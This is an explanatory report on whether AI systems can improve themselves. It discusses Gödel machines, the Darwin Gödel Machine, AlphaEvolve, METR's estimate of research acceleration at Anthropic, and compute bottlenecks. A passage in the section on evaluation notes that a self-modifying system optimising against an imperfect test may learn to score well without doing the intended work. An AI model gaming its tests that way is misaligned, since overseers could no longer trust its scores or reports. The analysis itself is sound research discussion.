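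### Zenil's argument against closed loops

Zenil and colleagues also argue that a model that learns only to imitate itself has no direction in which to improve. Let Q be the old model's distribution of outputs and R the new model's. If the new model trains on the old one's output in the usual way, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures how far the new model departs from the old one and is zero only if the two are identical, so the best possible successor under this objective is an exact copy.

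The argument assumes that imitation is the only objective, that the new model can represent the old one's output, and that training has enough samples to reach the optimum. With too few samples, the new model will differ from the old one, but nothing steers the difference toward improvement. The first assumption fails if something other than imitation selects among the outputs. Zenil and colleagues accept that self-play, proof checkers and tests of running programs all provide a signal for this selection, even if no human contributes any data. The argument therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

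The outside signal can also become very small. In another of their models, each generation mixes in a share of outside data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks towards zero, with 1 percent of it left after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The shares approach zero in both cases, but only the first series adds up to infinity.

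The argument is stronger against improvement without limit. A fixed evaluator defines a fixed task, such as winning at chess. An AI that kept improving in every field would also have to improve its evaluators, and if it judged them only by its own opinions, it could become more consistent without being right more often. Zenil and colleagues add that processing data can't create information about the outside world that the data didn't contain. Processing can still reveal consequences that nobody had worked out. An AI with a proof checker could learn much more mathematics without new observations, but it would eventually need an experiment to learn how an unfamiliar material behaves.

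The paper's full title says that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near without symbolic model synthesis", by which Zenil and colleagues mean building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them against evidence or formal rules. A neural network that does this counts, and they say the leading systems Fable and Astra already include some of it. The conclusion is therefore much narrower than the title may suggest, and it gives little reason to expect systems with good outside tests to plateau soon.

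*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it can't. The survey also cites an earlier finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

### When longer thinking stops helping

RLVR often teaches a model to think for longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's solutions averaged about 6,500 tokens, compared with about 3,200 for the base model, so part of the gain came from using about twice as much test-time compute. How much further such gains can go depends on the kind of problem.

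*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. A model's reliability score is the probability that it answers all four correctly on four attempts each, so one mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure.

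Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions with brief reasoning and 97.5 percent with longer reasoning. On questions about images, longer reasoning raised its score only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. Across all the models, about 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed.

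A likely explanation is that a model can reason only about what it has taken in from the image. If it has mistaken two overlapping keys for one, a longer chain of reasoning still starts from the wrong count. Arithmetic is different because the question contains everything the model needs, and the model can write down and check intermediate results.

Making more attempts also has limits. On average, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Better models overcome some of these failures. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 percent on the image questions, about 20 points more than Gemini 4 Carbon with longer thinking.

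## Programs that rewrite their own code

AlphaZero's self-play and the reinforcement learning of language models adjust the numbers inside a network, but people write the training program and choose the network's design. A program that could rewrite its own code could also change the training program and the design, including the method it uses to improve itself.

### Changing code only after a proof

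In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite would help. One part of the program works on its task, such as controlling a robot, while another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the program's hardware, surroundings and code, along with a utility function that scores how well the program will do over its remaining lifetime, taking into account the computing resources it uses.

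The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present program. If it finds a proof, the program switches to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Continuing with the present program would include searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber therefore calls such changes globally optimal.

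The program doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time needed to install the change. Speed gains like this are probably the easiest to justify, because the program's answers stay the same. A proof that a new learning method makes better decisions would depend on the program's surroundings, which the axioms may describe only loosely.

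Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore helpful rewrites whose benefit it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such rewrites either. But programmers adopt most improvements after testing them, without proof.

The more practical limit is the time needed to find proofs. Schmidhuber's initial search tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions and a useful program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 10^20. Even if that program needs only 100 steps, the search would take roughly 300,000 years to finish running it on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. The machine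 could speed up its search by rewriting it, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite helps.

### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system it describes improves a coding agent made up of a language model and the code around it, often called the harness. The harness contains the model's instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. The agent can rewrite the harness but not the model, which in the main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

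The system keeps an archive of agents and starts each round by choosing one as a parent. It is more likely to choose agents with high scores and few working offspring. An agent that solves 50 percent of the test tasks and has nine working offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 percent and has none.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the best agents attempt another 140. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

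Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part. The table's Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks.

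| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far has offspring | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest agent has offspring | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points even when the original agent wrote every change, and by another 11 when the improved agents wrote the changes. That extra gain is the best evidence in the experiment that the agents got better at making improvements, and not only at solving the test tasks. About 51 percent of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent wrote the changes. Three repeats of the full Polyglot run averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 10-point difference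 on that benchmark.

The archive mattered even more. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only its best agent would have discarded that line of agents.

### What the coding agents gained

Some of the changes gave the agent better tools, such as ones for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a short piece of text. Others made it attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. The second kind uses more computing on each task, so giving the original agent more attempts might have achieved part of the same gain.

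Zhang, Hu and colleagues also put the best SWE-bench agent's harness around other models. The harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini's from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. With the original harness, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one, so the crude tools had probably been limiting both. The new harness seems to have let the models use abilities they already had.

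The harness from the Polyglot run, which used o3-mini to solve the tasks, transferred less well to other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Transfer between the benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2, while the agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5. In another experiment, agents evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as agents evolved on all the languages.

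The model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. When the original agent wrote every change, progress slowed early. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the full system would have kept improving after 80 rounds, but they expect the underlying model to limit it. They suggest also letting the agent rewrite its model's training program, which would make every round far more expensive.

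Its successors change some of the parts that it kept fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. This should help it select agents that score poorly but lead to better ones. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes furthest by also making the procedure for modifying the agent editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in several domains.

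### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, rewrites programs for other purposes. The user supplies a first program, even a very crude one, and an evaluator that scores any version of it. The system picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model along with other good programs and their scores (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The model proposes changes, the evaluator runs the new program, and the result goes into the database for later rounds. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.

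FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its results improve when the underlying model does. Better models are not the only difference, since AlphaEvolve also gives its models much more information and can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch was limited to 10 to 20. Even so, this kind of search apparently depends on the quality of its ideas as well as their number.

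### Efficiency gains at Google

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. It made a matrix calculation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut training time by 1 percent.

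These are speed gains. The last one also feeds back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, but the feedback is weak. If a 23 percent gain saved only 1 percent of training time, the calculation took up about 5 percent of the total. Even eliminating it would have saved only that 5 percent, which illustrates Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

Small gains can still add up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI training algorithms has risen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. About 110 successive gains of 1 percent would produce a threefold gain. A system that routinely found such gains could therefore matter a great deal, as long as the improvements did not run out.

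According to Google DeepMind's update, also called *AlphaEvolve*, Google was regularly using the system by 2026 to design its next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, work that had previously taken people months. This shortens one step of chip and software development.

### New algorithms and mathematics

AlphaEvolve also found methods that people had not. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the usual method and 49 by one that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve improved a search program through 15 rounds of changes, and that program then found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

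Mathematicians had not found such a method in 56 years, so more time alone had not been enough. For most of that period, however, they lacked the computing power for such a search. The result is therefore some evidence of a gain in quality, but it's hard to tell whether it came from better ideas or a larger search.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems that require finding an object with certain properties. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. Many of the matched results were probably already the best possible. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method evidently does not depend on Google's own models.

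In a later result, people and AlphaEvolve shared the work. The number of steps needed to multiply two very large n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have been lowering the best known upper bound on ω (omega) for decades. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered it again in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Improvement |
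|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |

The researchers first reformulated the problem so that a computer could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, and designed a new way to optimise them. These changes produced about 60 percent of the 2026 improvement, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve refining their optimisation program. For a matrix with a million rows, the new bound lowers n^ω by only about 0.2 percent. The gains in the table have been shrinking, even with AI's help.

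All the improvements of the past 40 years have relied on one technique, the laser method. AlphaEvolve searched for better results within this technique because its evaluator scored only results of that kind. If going much lower requires a completely different approach, this search could not have found it.

### Improving at a task and improving at improving

Chen, Wang and Qu's 2026 survey distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, and they expect this process to converge. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and no outside standard stays fixed. Nearly all of the papers they reviewed study the bounded kind. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are also bounded, since people chose the tests and the systems could not change them.

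A second distinction is between improving an agent and improving the mechanism that changes it. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes the "improver". A fixed improver can produce a better agent in every round without itself getting better at making changes. Self-improvement is recursive only if the improver improves too.

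Only part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement process could itself improve. The agents became better at writing changes into their code, but the o1 model still decided what to change, and the rules for testing and selection stayed the same. AlphaEvolve can refine the instructions it gives its language models, and over time it can benefit from Gemini's faster training, but people still choose the problems and write the evaluators.

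*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve, and reports that most autonomous loops level off quickly, some after a few rounds. The 11 extra points on SWE-bench suggest that this ability can improve somewhat, but they don't show that it can keep improving. Showing that would require comparing how much early and late agents can achieve from the same starting point with the same budget.

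### The evaluation problem

A program that rewrites its own code can improve only in ways that its evaluator measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that success at coding tasks indicates skill at self-improvement, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. The assumption is reasonable for the skill of making a change, but coding tests measure less of the skill needed to decide which changes are worth making.

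Creating a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. Google DeepMind reports that most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve took a few hours to set up. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, experts spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before they got valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the results.

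Tests are also noisy. On 60 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent will typically score six or seven percentage points too high or too low. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so detecting a gain one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many. If gains shrink as a system improves, the amount of testing needed to detect them rises quickly, much as the computation needed to find proofs limits the original Gödel machine. A system that optimises hard against an imperfect test may also learn to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure.

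An evaluator can sometimes be less intelligent than the system it scores. Anyone can check that a matrix method with 48 multiplications gives the right answer, even if they could never have found the method. A proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have written. In such fields, a fixed evaluator could guide improvement far beyond human level.

No quick evaluator of this kind exists for general ability. People can't easily tell which of two superhuman research plans is better, and carrying out both might take years. They can test an AI on many narrower tasks, but doing better on those doesn't guarantee better judgement elsewhere. Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is more reliable. They add that even a perfect evaluator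 wouldn't settle which problems deserve attention.

This supports Ord's doubt that current methods would succeed where nobody has a clear way to rate the results. Skills from programming and mathematics might carry over to such work, but the mixed transfer between coding benchmarks shows that they might not.

### Proposed ways to improve the evaluator

One remedy is to use less computing for testing. AlphaEvolve can give new programs easy tests first and spend more computing only on those that pass. It can also ask a language model to judge qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. This lets it optimise for more things, but the model's ability limits how good the judgements are.

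Another approach is to let the tests improve along with the system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators and agents together but limits changes to the evaluators within each period to give the agents a stable target. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks. This could keep the tests from becoming too easy. But evaluators that evolve with an AI could also share its blind spots. When Go programs misjudged rings of stones, for example, their opponents in self-play had the same weakness.

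Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that an AI may need to simulate and examine its own workings before it can keep improving without help. They draw an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which need a description of themselves to build machines as complex as they are. Current language models have only partial access to their own workings. Fuller access might help an AI predict which changes are worth testing, but it isn't clear that it's necessary. Developers improve models through training without understanding most of what happens inside them, and an AI could train its successor in the same way.

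Real-world results, such as whether a new drug helps patients or a new chip runs faster, would remain a valid test at any level of intelligence. But these tests are slow and expensive, so relying on them would lengthen each round of improvement.

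## AI doing AI research at the leading laboratories

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each improve one part of an AI system while people handle the rest. At the leading AI laboratories, agents now help with almost every step of building the next model. People still direct the work, but AI does enough of it that outsiders are trying to measure how much it speeds up progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's classification to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of the text the agents produce. That share probably understates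 planning, since a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### More code and more experiments

As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

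Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what it implies for research as a whole. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also doubtful for the earlier part of the period, since many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025.

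Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This is a speed gain, since a person could have done the work, but Anthropic probably would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on it. Estimates of speed can be too high if people fill their time with tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who work with AI.

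By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Until June, they had worked less in total than the people. The number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who run experiments, also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company had much more computing power by then.

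A day of work by an AI agent is less valuable than a day of work by a person. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes its present system as a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google's AlphaEvolve, which automates a narrower range of work, has slightly shortened Gemini's training and helps design AI chips.

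On one narrow task, Claude does much better than a skilled researcher can in a working day. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. Part of Claude's advantage may be in the quality of its work rather than its speed, but the published comparison with people stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show whether a researcher with several weeks would have found the same improvements.

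### Choosing what to try

Anthropic's best example of independent research by AI is a study of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments and shared findings with one another, closed 97 percent.

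The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a normal week, so more time might have brought the people closer to the agents' result. The agents also used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

A second experiment tested judgement more directly. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64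 percent of the time in April 2026.

The models beat the researcher at moments selected because the researcher had gone wrong, which is not very impressive. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Comparing the two models is more informative because both faced the same moments. Mythos Preview beat the researcher at about 17 more of them than the other model did, which suggests some improvement in judgement, though a Claude model was the judge.

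If AI's judgement stopped improving, people would still have to choose research directions. Anthropic argues that this would slow progress less than one might expect, because ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good argument that AI can speed up research people already know how to do, but a weaker one that AI would go far beyond the human level, since that might depend on the rare ideas.

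### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Lines of code and numbers of experiments measure activity, and a laboratory could double both without building better models any sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the models themselves.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

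The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that dating each model by when most employees could use it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

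The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

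Most of the METR team concluded, based partly on evidence METR could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The acceleration is far smaller than the other multipliers that people quote for Anthropic.

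| Measure at Anthropic | Multiplier | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Researchers' median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 | Working without AI |
| Staff's average estimate of their own speedup, October 2026 | 12 | Working without the most capable internal model |
| Rise in the capabilities index | 1.9 | The rate before October 2025 |

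The two estimates by staff are the weakest evidence. The estimate of 12 comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an experiment with open-source developers in early 2025, METR (2026) found that AI made their tasks take 19 percent longer. In a later study with newer AI, returning developers took about 18 percent less time and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both estimates were also consistent with no gain. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the selection of developers and tasks distorted the later study.

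Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the central conclusion, although METR could say where the redactions affected its findings. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

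Anthropic's internal estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speedup from AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

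If the rate did double, by October 2026 Anthropic had reached a level that the old trend would have reached about a year later. This would be a gain in research speed. The new models may do things that the old ones could not do in any practical amount of time, but new models also did this when people wrote all the code. A faster pace doesn't show that AI systems doing research can build models that human researchers never could.

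### Where the acceleration came from

Progress can speed up without any help from AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, when laboratories were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This new way of training probably caused the speedup, and a similar change could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

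METR judged that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80 percent estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. Interviews suggest that AI helped partly by making experiments quicker to implement. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

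*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that the model's large jump in scores might be temporary, because Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, perhaps 10^27 operations. METR was later confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, which removes a plausible alternative.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. A laboratory that advances the frontier without record amounts of training compute must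 be getting more capability from each operation.

Training compute is only part of what a laboratory uses, because researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

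(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, 55 percent of the extra growth comes from labour. After accounting for the additional experiment compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, and AI may still have made the extra experiments worth paying for. But the difference matters for self-improvement, because an AI can't double its experiment compute just by writing better code. Part of the feedback therefore depends on how many chips the company can buy.

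### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the researchers' speed from METR's estimate. Effective compute grows through both training compute and more efficient software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all of the acceleration must come from software.

If software contributed half of the old growth and the other half continues at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast as before to double total growth. If software contributed 80 percent, as it might have if Kaplan is right, it must improve 2.25 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

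Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain it keeps rising. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times the labour.

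This means that researchers would have to do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not achieve as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar standard to an earlier claim. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be as happy with no AI and staff who did four hours of work in every hour as it is with Mythos. According to the post, Mythos was very unlikely to have produced a gain that large.

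Cotra's estimate fits the staff's average of 12, but both might be wrong. If experiment compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller speedup of researchers would be enough. Either way, making researchers much faster seems to speed up progress only modestly, because they must still wait for experiments.

### Whether experiments will become the bottleneck

How much this matters depends on whether faster researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the model behind Cotra's estimate, they always can to some extent. If the compute for experiments is fixed, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast.

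Labour and experiments might instead be poor substitutes, like cooks and ovens. One simple formula for the pace of research in this case is 2/(1/L + 1/C), where L is labour and C is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. The table shows how the pace changes in each case if C stays at 1.

| Research labour | Pace if labour can partly replace experiments | Pace if they are poor substitutes |
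|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

In the last column, even infinitely fast researchers can only double the pace. The two columns differ little for a small speedup, so past data may fit both, which would leave the long-run outcome uncertain.

The companies treat computing as scarce. OpenAI expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model. Researchers' use of chips for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, evidently because researchers had other experiments waiting for chips.

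There are several replies to the argument that limited computing will stop the acceleration. AI could learn more from the same chips by designing experiments that need less computing or by finding errors in an experiment before it runs. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help, and here a gain in quality might matter more than a gain in speed. AI could also increase the supply of computing. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the feedback loop in software from others, such as one in which AI designs better chips. Those other loops aren't limited to a fixed stock of chips, but they are slower because the new chips have to be manufactured.

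*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Some bottlenecks have already appeared outside the experiments. Anthropic found that human review of code became one as Claude wrote more of the code, and it now has Claude review code too. The company estimated that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

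Several forecasters expect the acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also notes that some specialists had expected far less acceleration than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. These underestimates are a reason to take the faster forecasts seriously, but one year of growth can't show how soon experiments or judgement will limit the acceleration.

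### Measuring the returns to research

In the growth models, software progress can accelerate by itself only if software efficiency grows faster than research inputs. Forethought found that it probably has, but the answer depends on what counts as an input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses figures for a laboratory in which research computing grew at a rate of 1.3, research staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. It gives computing two thirds of the weight, so the combined inputs grew at about 1.15. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is then about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

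A self-improving AI with a fixed stock of chips would do worse than this ratio implies. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but adds no chips for experiments. If labour has only a third of the weight, the combined input rises by 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)) instead of doubling. This cuts the effective return from 0.96 to about 0.32, well below 1, so progress in software would slow down unless the supply of computing also grew.

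The weights matter as much as the growth rates. With labour weighted at a third, the original ratio would have to exceed 3 for software progress to accelerate by itself, compared with only about 1.8 under Tadepalli's weight of 0.55. Laboratories have usually added staff and computing at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing what they achieve, which would measure the compute bottleneck directly.

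Evidence of diminishing returns can also depend on the scale of the graph. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a test score. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, the scores form a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the curve rises steeply and then seems to flatten, because starting from one unit of compute, the first 10 points take 9 more units, the next 10 take 90 and the next 10 take 900. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues for the logarithmic axis because the curves for different tests then have roughly the same symmetrical shape.

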